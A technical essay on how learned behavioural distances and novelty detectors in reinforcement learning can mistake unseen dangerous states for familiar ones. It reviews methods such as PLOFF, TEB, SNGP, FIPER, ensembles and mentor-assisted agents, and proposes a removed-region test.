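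GELATO's metric depends only on the next state, not on rewards or anything later, so it is not a full behavioural distance. Paths that leave the region of the data tend to be long, which makes unseen pairs less likely to be mistaken for familiar ones. But if the encoder maps an unseen pair to the same vector as a recorded one, the path between them has length zero, and the unseen pair looks familiar. Like Dadashi and colleagues, Tennenholtz and Mannor judged their metric mainly by the policies it produced.

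### Why stable training doesn't make the distances correct

Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach seems to share the weaknesses of naive offline methods, because it estimates quantities for state-action pairs that may be absent from the data. They argue that divergence is unlikely because training minimises a positive quantity, and that learning the distance is therefore more stable than learning an optimal policy.

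A better reason to expect more stability is that PLOFF's distance averages over random actions, so its recursion doesn't favour the largest errors, whereas an algorithm that learns an optimal policy tends to select overestimated actions. A lower limit of zero doesn't stop distances from growing. If Φ always placed pairs with random actions much further apart than recorded pairs, the distances could explode, as they did with the faulty dynamics head.

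Dadashi and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for the distance because larger values caused instability on the datasets recorded by human operators, which contain the fewest transitions. This shortens the distance's horizon. A reward 50 steps away counts for 0.5% of an immediate one at γ = 0.9, compared with 61% at γ = 0.99. Two actions whose consequences first differ after 50 steps are therefore almost the same distance from everything, even with complete data.

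Training can also be perfectly stable and leave the distances wrong. Suppose a robot is in state $s$ and has two actions. Action 0 earns 1 and leaves it in $s$, while action 1 switches it off, after which it earns 0 forever. The dataset contains only action 0. The true distance $d$ between the two actions includes an immediate reward gap of 1. A random next action then has a 50% chance of switching off the first copy of the robot as well, so

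$$d = 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12\, d \approx 1.8$$

With one recorded transition, training can only compare that transition with itself. Every network correctly gives a distance of zero for this comparison, so the loss is zero from the start and the weights never change. If the untrained Φ places the two actions 0.1 apart, the novelty score of action 1 stays at 0.1. The Euclidean distance between the raw actions is 1, which is also wrong, but it doesn't depend on the starting weights.

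### Exploration corrects only one kind of error

An exploring agent can use the same kind of score in the opposite way, by seeking out states far from its experience. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* describes one such method, TEB. TEB measures the distance from the current state to an "anchor", an average over a batch of recent experience, rather than to the nearest recorded state. $\Psi_t$ denotes this distance at step $t$, and the subscript distinguishes it from the network $\Psi$ above. The agent's extra reward for a step is $\gamma\Psi_{t+1} - \Psi_t$.

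If γ is 0.99 and the distance rises from 2 to 5, the agent gains 2.95. It loses 3.02 if it goes straight back, so it can't profit from moving back and forth. Over a long run the extra rewards nearly cancel out, and the paper proves that they leave the optimal policy unchanged. The proof treats the distance as a fixed function of the state, but in practice the anchor and the networks change during training.

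In seven mazes, TEB visited more of the map than ten other exploration methods. In one square maze it covered 87% in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the next best. But the states in these mazes are two coordinates, which TEB used directly without training an encoder, so the result is evidence for the bonus but not for a learned distance. TEB did train an encoder on camera images of six robot-arm tasks, and had the highest success rate on five of them. On a task of pushing an object back, it reached 98.4%, compared with 65.0% for RAP, the behavioural method mentioned earlier. Removing the bonus lowered performance on all but one of the tasks where this was tested.

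An exploring agent has an advantage over PLOFF because its errors can lead it to collect new data. If new wallpaper gives a harmless room a high score, the agent goes in, records what happens and can learn that the room is ordinary. If a room with a trapdoor gets a low score, the bonus gives the agent no reason to enter, so the error can persist. Random variation in its actions may still take it there, but if the chance is 1% per episode, there is a 37% probability that it won't have entered after 100 episodes.

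The consequences of each error depend on how the agent uses the score:

| Use of a high score | After a false alarm | After false familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Seek out the state | The agent visits and collects data that can correct the score | The agent has no special reason to visit |
| Avoid the state, offline | The agent gives up a harmless option | The agent may choose a harmful option |
| Ask for help | The agent asks an unnecessary question | The agent acts without asking |

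In the offline setting, neither error produces new data. An agent that asks a mentor for help is more like the explorer, because each answer is new data, but it gets answers only where it asks.

### When the agent asks for help only at high scores

The guarantee that Plaut and colleagues prove for their help-seeking agent still holds when distances are overestimated, but can fail when they are underestimated. The proof assumes local generalisation, which limits how much less safe a mentor's action can become per unit of distance. If a distance satisfies this limit, so does any larger one, so overestimates only make the agent ask more questions. But if the encoder maps an unseen state to the same vector as a recorded one, the assumption requires the mentor's old action to be just as safe in the new state. If the action is less safe there, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent won't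 ask for help because it measures no distance between the two states.

Acting in the state may not reveal the error in time. In the model of *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent never observes its payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. In the real world, an agent can't observe this probability either, only whether a catastrophe occurred. An agent that takes a 5% risk of catastrophe ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

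Asking for advice at random can reduce the problem. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) proposes an agent that asks with a probability proportional to a state's novelty score and updates its novelty model only when it receives advice. If a state's score stays at 2% of the level that guarantees a question, the agent has a 2% chance of asking on each visit and a 64% chance of asking at least once in 50 visits. But it never asks if the score is exactly zero, and a 2% chance of asking gives little protection in a state where the first mistake is fatal.

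In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) observed something very like false familiarity in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent often jumped over the coin and kept going right. It could ask a second agent, trained on the changed levels, to choose its action. The researchers tested several rules for when to ask, each on 1,000 levels.

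Rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action mostly triggered at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. An anomaly detector applied to the agent's internal vectors did about as well as asking at random, and its questions were not correlated with the coin appearing in the middle of the level.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly on the changed levels. The rule based on the images triggered requests 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule based on the agent's internal vectors triggered them 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, because it had learned to do so near ledges, where the coin often was. They suggest that the agent's vectors don't represent the coin at all, because during training the agent could earn every reward by heading right.

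The experiment shows how training for reward can remove the feature that makes a new situation different, although the agent's encoder was not trained on a behavioural distance and the detector did not use a nearest-neighbour score. An exact behavioural distance would distinguish levels with the moved coin, because going right no longer earns the same reward, but the training levels included no such case.

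### A direct test with a removed region

Researchers could measure false familiarity directly in an environment they fully understand:

1. Choose a deterministic environment small enough to compute every behavioural distance exactly. A grid of 100 cells with four actions has 400 state-action pairs and about 80,000 distances between them.
2. Remove every transition that enters, leaves or takes place inside one region.
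3. Train the encoder on what remains, and compute the novelty score of each removed state.
4. Compute the true score of the same state, as its exact distance to the nearest state still in the data.
5. Repeat with different regions, starting weights and amounts of data.

The removed regions should include some that behave like the rest and some that don't. If every removed room contained a trapdoor, a detector that flagged anything absent from the data would score perfectly. Including an exact copy of a familiar room, as in Castro's duplicated grid, would expose its false alarms. The comparison should also include an encoder trained on the complete data. If a trapdoor room's true score is 10, and this encoder gives it 9 while the encoder trained without the room gives it 1, missing data account for most of the second encoder's error.

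No published study appears to have run this whole test on a learned behavioural distance, but several have run parts of it. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, trained value networks on different parts of a one-dimensional random walk and mapped the errors. The networks were fairly accurate between recorded points and just beyond them, but often poor further away. Their experiment is close to the proposed design, but it measured errors in values rather than in distances or novelty scores.

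Li and colleagues also removed two small areas, both on the way to the goal, from recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze. Three standard offline methods then did much worse, while their method, DOGE, stayed competitive. DOGE allows actions within a certain learned distance of the data, but it learns that distance from Euclidean distances between actions, so the distance doesn't depend on the actions' consequences. The result shows that excessive caution about a harmless gap can hurt performance, but not whether DOGE would have detected a dangerous one.

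Removing data does not always create a real gap. *Augmenting Offline RL with Unlabeled Data* (2024) reports experiments that removed the densest 60% of a hopping robot's data along one measurement at a time. For all but one of the 11 measurements, the removal only slightly changed the distribution of values and the scores of the resulting policies. A removed-region test should therefore check how far the removed states are from the remaining data.

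The closest measurement of novelty itself is in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021), which trained groups of networks on one dataset to predict the next state, then tested them on datasets that other policies had collected. It also trained policies inside the learned models, picked the ones whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their states and actions in the simulator to find the true next states. The table gives rank correlations between estimated uncertainty and actual prediction error, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

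| Uncertainty estimate | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined spread of the networks' predictions | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Difference between one network and the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Two of these estimates ranked errors fairly well, but the third was nearly useless despite its similar purpose. On HalfCheetah, even the better two became less reliable in the situations that policies had learned to exploit. Lu and colleagues also found that good estimates tracked prediction error more closely than they tracked distance from the data. They could show high confidence far from the data, which is desirable where the model generalises correctly.

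The same design would work for behavioural distances, with summed reward gaps in place of next-state errors, but a high correlation would not rule out false familiarity. If a score ranked 990 harmless states perfectly but gave ten dangerous ones zero, the correlation could still be close to 1. The test therefore has to count the states whose true score is above the threshold and whose learned score is below it.

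### What held-out data can calibrate

Someone with only a dataset can still choose the threshold carefully, for example by keeping some independent recordings out of training and using their novelty scores. Suppose there are 99 held-out scores and the threshold is the 95th smallest. A new state from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, even if the encoder is bad.

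The samples must be independent, but neighbouring steps of a single run are not. If the training data include the steps just before and after a held-out state, its nearest neighbour will be unusually close. The threshold will then be too low, and the agent will raise too many alarms in new runs. Holding out whole runs avoids this.

The 5% limit also applies only to states like those the behaviour policy visited. It doesn't cover a familiar room with new wallpaper, which may never appear in the held-out data. Estimating the false-alarm rate for such harmless changes requires examples of them.

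Held-out samples provide even less information about misses. In the corridor example, suppose the recorded positions are 0.001 apart with the warning light off. With a weight of 10 on position, their vectors are 0.01 apart, so every held-out position lies within 0.005 of a recorded one, and a threshold of 0.005 gives no false alarms. With the light on, the agent misses state X if the weight on the light is 0.1 and flags it if the weight is 8. The light is off in every held-out sample, so both encoders get the same scores and threshold, and calibration can't distinguish them.

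The same thing happened in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues set their thresholds at percentiles of the scores on the original levels. For the rules based on action uncertainty, a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask about 20% of the time on the changed levels too, so the rate of questions alone gave almost no sign that the levels had changed. Most of the questions came at the wall rather than at the coin.

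Estimating the miss rate requires states that are new to the encoder and whose consequences are known. A user can create them by hiding whole regions of the dataset from the encoder, instead of random samples, and then comparing the novelty scores with distances estimated from the hidden recordings. If the agent flags nine out of ten hidden regions that behave differently, that is useful evidence that it can flag similar regions. It doesn't guarantee a 90% chance of flagging the next new region, because the behaviour policy visited all ten hidden regions and may have avoided the places that differ most.

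## Which remedies bring in information from outside the dataset?

The two-world argument still holds for states the behaviour policy never reached, and only information from outside the dataset can rule out one of the worlds. That information could come from an assumption about which inputs are alike, an encoder trained on other data, a simulator, a new recording or a person's answer. Separate novelty detectors and ensembles of networks are also popular. They add much less information, but an agent can use them to detect when it needs more.

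### Encoders that must keep inputs apart

A bi-Lipschitz constraint is meant to prevent feature collapse. For every pair of inputs, it requires

$$L_1\, d_X(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\, d_X(x_1,x_2)$$

where $d_X$ is a distance between inputs that the designer chooses, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps clearly different inputs apart. The upper bound keeps a tiny change in the input from moving the vector far. Both apply to the unseen state X as much as to recorded states, which is how the constraint adds something that the data lack.

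Researchers usually build such an encoder from residual blocks, which add a learned change to their input: $f(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ changes by at most α per unit of distance between inputs. If α is below 1, $g$ can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs, so the block multiplies their distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by scaling down any weight matrix that could stretch a vector too much. For a stack of $B$ blocks, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give the constants

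$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^B, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^B$$

With ten blocks and α = 0.5, two inputs at distance 1 can end up between 0.001 and 58 apart. At α = 0.1 the range narrows to between 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can do little more than copy its input.

Their method, SNGP, combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. DUE, from van Amersfoort and colleagues, is the constrained version of GPDNN in the earlier table and uses a different approximation. The choice of approximation affects uncertainty in gaps in the data. In a one-dimensional test with an empty stretch between the training points, SNGP's predictions in the gap were very uncertain after training on 1,000 points but had almost no uncertainty after a million, although none of those points lay in the gap. DUE's predictions there remained uncertain in both cases.

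Mukhoti and colleagues used a simpler method, DDU, which trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, fits one Gaussian to the vectors of each class, and treats low density as a sign of novelty. The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The last column uses CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images much more than house numbers do.

| Method | House numbers, van Amersfoort and colleagues | House numbers, Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues |
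|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DUE | 0.958 | – | – |
| DDU | – | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Five ordinary networks together | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.921 |

The constraint helped, but an ordinary classifier was already good at this task, and the gain on the more similar photographs was only about 0.02.

DUE's uncertainty was also useful for deciding when to consult an expert. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used DUE to predict how individuals would respond to a treatment. When the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty went to an expert, DUE's typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when a random 10% did. For a group of five networks, the corresponding errors were 0.76 and 1.14. Like DUE, *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses residual blocks with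 spectral normalisation, in this case to model climate and gene activity.

### The conflict with a behavioural distance

A behavioural encoder should give the same vector to two images that look different but lead to the same rewards, but the lower bound keeps their vectors apart. Suppose new wallpaper changes the image of a room by 100 units, while a small lever that opens a trapdoor changes it by 1. The wallpaper's minimum score is then 100 times the lever's, whatever the value of $L_1$. To guarantee that an unseen room with a lever scores at least 5, $L_1$ has to be 5, and the wallpaper then scores at least 500. Lowering $L_1$ to 0.01 allows the wallpaper to score as little as 1, but guarantees the lever a score of only 0.01.

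Liu and colleagues' definition avoids this conflict by requiring a "suitable" input distance. For sentences, that means a distance in meaning rather than in spelling. For an agent's states, it would have to be small when only the wallpaper differs and large when a lever differs, which makes it a behavioural distance that the designer would need to know before training. Liu and colleagues also consider strict preservation of distances undesirable in practice, because it limits what the encoder can learn.

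Networks for images don't satisfy the constraint anyway. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one is bi-Lipschitz. The corridor encoder, for example, maps two inputs, position $u$ and warning light $v$, to a single number, $10u + w_v v$. Even with a generous weight of 8 on the light, position 0.8 with the light off and position 0 with the light on both map to 8. A second output would prevent this. The encoder in DUE turns an image of 3,072 numbers into a vector of 640, so it must also map some different images to the same vector.

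The other departure from the theory is the size of the limit, which Van Amersfoort and colleagues set to 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. At α = 3, the lower factor 1 − α is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

Smith and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the method works anyway. Downsampling layers, which shrink an image inside the network, discard fine detail but keep broad patterns of light and dark. Under some conditions, residual blocks with a limit below 1 preserve distances between those patterns. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, they found no violations of the property their theorem predicts. With limits between 3 and 9, the property held in 85% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the block.

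They then searched for counterexamples by changing an image step by step in directions that left its vector almost unchanged. This produced very different images with nearly the same vector, including pairs that differed mainly in their broad patterns. Filtering out fine detail after every block prevented the pairs that differed in broad patterns, but greatly reduced accuracy. Very different natural images may rarely have such similar vectors, but a policy that searches for overestimated actions is closer to this deliberate search than to a random sample of photographs. Downsampling also tends to lose details such as a lever or a crack in the floor.

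### A detector that ignores consequences

An agent can avoid the conflict by using two representations. One learns the behavioural distance and can merge states without restriction. The other, which uses no rewards or later states, serves only to check whether the data cover a state.

For short lists of physical measurements, the distance to the nearest recorded state can be enough to judge novelty. The Euclidean version of PLOFF scored almost as well on average as the version with a learned distance. Images need a different method, and one option is to use random features. Random network distillation takes a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on familiar inputs. The two networks' outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, and the size of that difference is the novelty score.

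Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a case where a worse model of the familiar data made a better detector. They fitted Gaussians to the vectors of an image classifier, and as they made the fit steadily worse, detection of new images steadily improved. An input's density measures how common it is among familiar data, but detection depends on how much more common it would be among new data, which the model has never seen.

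They also found that removing irrelevant features, by restricting a distance-based detector to the most useful directions in the vectors, raised its AUROC by more than 0.1 on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the new images, and directions that helped detect one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse.

### "Is it in the data?" before "does it matter?"

With a separate detector, the agent can follow a two-part rule:

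1. Check whether the data cover the state. If they do, use the learned behavioural distance, bearing in mind that missing transitions can make it wrong even there.
2. If they don't, ignore the learned distance and find out from another source whether the difference matters.

Flagging every unseen state avoids circular reasoning because the agent never uses the learned distance to decide whether to trust that same distance. The drawback is that every unseen state then needs attention, including the harmless ones. If an agent meets 100 unseen states and 90 are harmless, it catches the ten dangerous ones but also raises 90 false alarms.

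Using the behavioural distance to decide which flagged states are harmless brings back the circularity, because the dataset can't reveal how many dangerous states the distance wrongly clears. Suppose 90 harmless and 10 dangerous states are flagged. If the distance correctly clears 80% of the harmless states and wrongly clears 30% of the dangerous ones, false alarms fall from 90 to 18, but the agent enters three dangerous states. If it wrongly clears 90% of the dangerous ones, the agent enters nine, and the dataset can't show which rate is right.

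Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a similar rule on robots. Their system, FIPER, predicts that a robot will fail its task if, over a short period, its observations look new according to random network distillation and the policy's choice of actions is uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible action sequences and estimates their entropy, which is low if the sequences fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and higher if they don't.

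The robots had learned five tasks from demonstrations, three in simulation and two in the real world. The researchers set the thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one. They then changed things such as the size of the blocks or the starting shape of a rope. In some of the changed runs the robot still succeeded, so the test can distinguish harmless novelty from harmful novelty. The table compares requiring both warnings with accepting either:

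| Warnings required | Type of threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Band around the average score | 72% | 16% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both | Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Either | Band around the average score | 98% | 82% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either | Set separately for each time step | 100% | 95% |

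Requiring both warnings greatly reduced false alarms but missed between 9% and 41% of the failures. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either warning when a failure could hurt someone. An older detector flagged 76% of the successful runs on its own. Its score, the distance from the policy's vector to the nearest cluster of familiar vectors, closely resembles a nearest-neighbour novelty score.

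The figures probably overstate FIPER's performance somewhat, because the researchers chose the length of the time window and the type of threshold using the results across all five tasks, a choice that requires examples of failure. They also prove a limit on false alarms for the band and the constant threshold, but it covers only successful runs in unchanged conditions, and they prove no such limit on missed failures.

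FIPER's two warnings aren't fully independent of the policy either. The random network takes the policy's own encoded vectors as input, so if the policy's encoder has merged a new obstacle with a familiar one, the detector can't distinguish them. A safer design would give the detector the raw images or the vectors of an encoder that had no part in training the policy. The other warning depends on the policy being uncertain, but a policy can be confident and wrong. In CoinRun, the agent ran confidently past the coin and became uncertain only at the wall. A rule that requires both warnings would miss that mistake even if the novelty detector worked perfectly.

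### Several networks that learned from the same data

Another common remedy is to train several encoders or dynamics models from different starting weights. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but they extrapolate differently elsewhere, so disagreement can serve as a warning.

This works poorly in the corridor example. The trained encoders differ only in the weight on the warning light, which keeps its random starting value. State X, in the middle of the corridor with the light on, gets a novelty score of 0 unless that weight is above 5 or below −5. If starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, this happens less than one time in a million. Five encoders would almost certainly all give X a score of 0, although its true score is 10.

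The encoders would instead give different estimates of the distance between X and the same position with the light off. These estimates would typically lie between 0 and 2, whereas their estimates for pairs of recorded states would match exactly. This difference is a useful sign that the data contain no information about the light. But it would be just as large if the light were harmless, so it can settle only the first part of the two-part rule.

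Ordinary training practices can remove even this signal. Weight decay discourages overfitting by shrinking every weight slightly at each update. If it multiplies weights by 0.999 each time, a weight that no data support falls to 0.005% of its starting value after 10,000 updates. The light then has almost no effect on the output of any of the five encoders, so they agree. Liu and colleagues point out that, more generally, a group of networks inherits any mistake that all its members share. Dynamics models would share a mistake if their predictions all drifted towards the average next state, which experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest could happen.

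Li, Lu and colleagues argue that disagreement also fades as the familiar data grow, because more data leave less uncertainty about the models' weights. In one test, they trained a classifier's last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training images, detection of other classes got worse, approaching that of a single model. However, the argument applies only to weights that the data determine. If the light is always off, an exact calculation gives the same uncertainty about its weight after ten observations as after ten million.

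Groups of networks are still among the best detectors in practice. The five-network group came first or close to first in each column of the AUROC table, though it took about five times the computation of one network. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the best disagreement measures also tracked the errors of dynamics models fairly well, but less so in states that a policy had learned to exploit. Members trained on different datasets would have different information, and so a better chance of disagreeing where it matters.

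### Encoders that have seen more of the world

We can't expect an encoder to keep a feature that never varied in its training data or that its training task didn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its vectors to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because telling cats from vehicles had not required the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

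Broader training data can supply such features. An encoder that has seen many buildings with warning lights on and off is more likely to represent the light, even if the robot's own dataset never shows one lit. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models with broader pretraining were better at detecting new images, but improved slowly on hard cases. Even with their largest model, which was trained on internet-scale image data, a linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and new images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC. Detectors without labelled examples did worse. A nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, so their claim that the linear classifier's error is irreducible for any detector using these vectors is too strong.

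This evidence comes from image classification. For an agent, continued training on a behavioural distance can also make the encoder discard the light again. Freezing the pretrained encoder and using it only for the first part of the rule avoids this. The agent can then detect that the light is on, but not whether it means danger. Recordings from the other buildings could provide that information too, if they include rewards and warning lights mean the same thing everywhere.

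Designers can also add examples of novelty and train a model to flag them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. A related method trains the model to be uncertain on a large collection of unfamiliar images. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested this method, it improved the detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects that looked different from usual, so an agent trained this way would have more trouble with a familiar room that had new wallpaper.

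### Simulators and new recordings

A simulator can provide the missing transitions. It can place the robot in X, follow the policy, and add up the discounted reward gaps between that run and runs from recorded states. An encoder then doesn't have to extrapolate to X, although the simulator might. Suppose the simulator gets the sequence of states right but each reward is off by up to 0.05. The gap between two runs can then be off by 0.1 at every step, so the distance can be off by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99. The simulator rules out one of the two worlds only because its designer has already assumed that the other is real. If the designer leaves out the trapdoor, the computed distance between the two rooms will be zero, however precise the rest of the simulator is.

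Real recordings don't depend on such a decision. In the two-world example, one recorded step from X is enough to tell the worlds apart. That step also gives the recursion a target for X, so it can correct errors at earlier states that lead to X. In the trapdoor example, the recording has to include someone pulling the lever as well as visiting the room.

The remaining difficulty is deciding where to collect new data. If the learned distance directs the search, the robot will skip new states that the distance wrongly treats as familiar, just as an exploring agent does. A separate detector would guide the search better because it also identifies unseen states that the behavioural encoder has merged with recorded ones. But visiting those states may be dangerous. Römer and colleagues set up their method without recorded failures, partly because producing failures can endanger the robot and its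 surroundings. A person controlling the robot remotely could collect some of these transitions more safely, but would probably also avoid the worst outcomes, so the new dataset might lack them too.

### Mentors and the distance they depend on

Asking a mentor provides outside information exactly when the agent needs it, and here there is a theory of how often an agent must ask. It takes the distance as given. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the mentor's choice there. In symbols, the local generalisation that Plaut and colleagues assume is

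$$|\mu(s,m(s)) - \mu(s,m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

for some constant $L$. Since their agent asks whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than ε away, a mistake costs at most $L\varepsilon$ in safety. With $L = 0.5$ and ε = 0.02, that is one percentage point. The total cost is at most this amount times the number of mistakes that the underlying learning algorithm makes.

A correct distance isn't enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that in the worst case an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when local generalisation holds. The proof divides a line of states into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the next. Suppose there are 1,000 sections, $L = 1$, and the agent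 has asked in only a few of them. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 4,000, but an agent that guesses wrong on 500,000 of a million steps will almost surely cause a catastrophe.

The positive results therefore also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. Even then, the number of questions depends heavily on the number of dimensions, $n$. In the version by Plaut and colleagues, the agent asks about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions at random over $T$ steps, regardless of distance. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 534,000 in ten, not counting the questions it asks about unfamiliar states.

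If the agent learns the distance instead, the guarantee can fail in several ways. The mildest is an error of scale. An encoder that makes all distances ten times too small makes $L$ ten times larger. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, and its threshold shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, so a long enough run makes up for the error. But the bound on the total shortfall, ignoring logarithmic terms, returns to its old value only when $T$ is 10,000 times larger in one dimension and $10^{22}$ times larger in ten dimensions.

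A longer run can't make up for feature collapse. If a new state has the same feature vector as an earlier one, but the action the mentor took in the earlier state is less safe in the new one, no constant $L$ satisfies the inequality.

Continuing to train the encoder causes a different problem, because the proof assumes a fixed distance when counting how many questions the agent needs to cover the states it meets. If training moves the vectors after each answer, states that were close to an earlier question may no longer be, and the count no longer holds. Freezing the encoder keeps the distance fixed but leaves any existing collapse in place.

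The random questions don't depend on the distance, so they could be used to check it. If the mentor chooses different actions in two states that the encoder places very close together, the encoder may have merged states that call for different behaviour. The mentor might also have been choosing between two equally good actions, so someone would have to ask why the choices differed. In one dimension and over a million steps, the agent asks at random on only about 3% of steps, so on its first visit to a state that it wrongly considers familiar, it would almost always act before anyone had checked.
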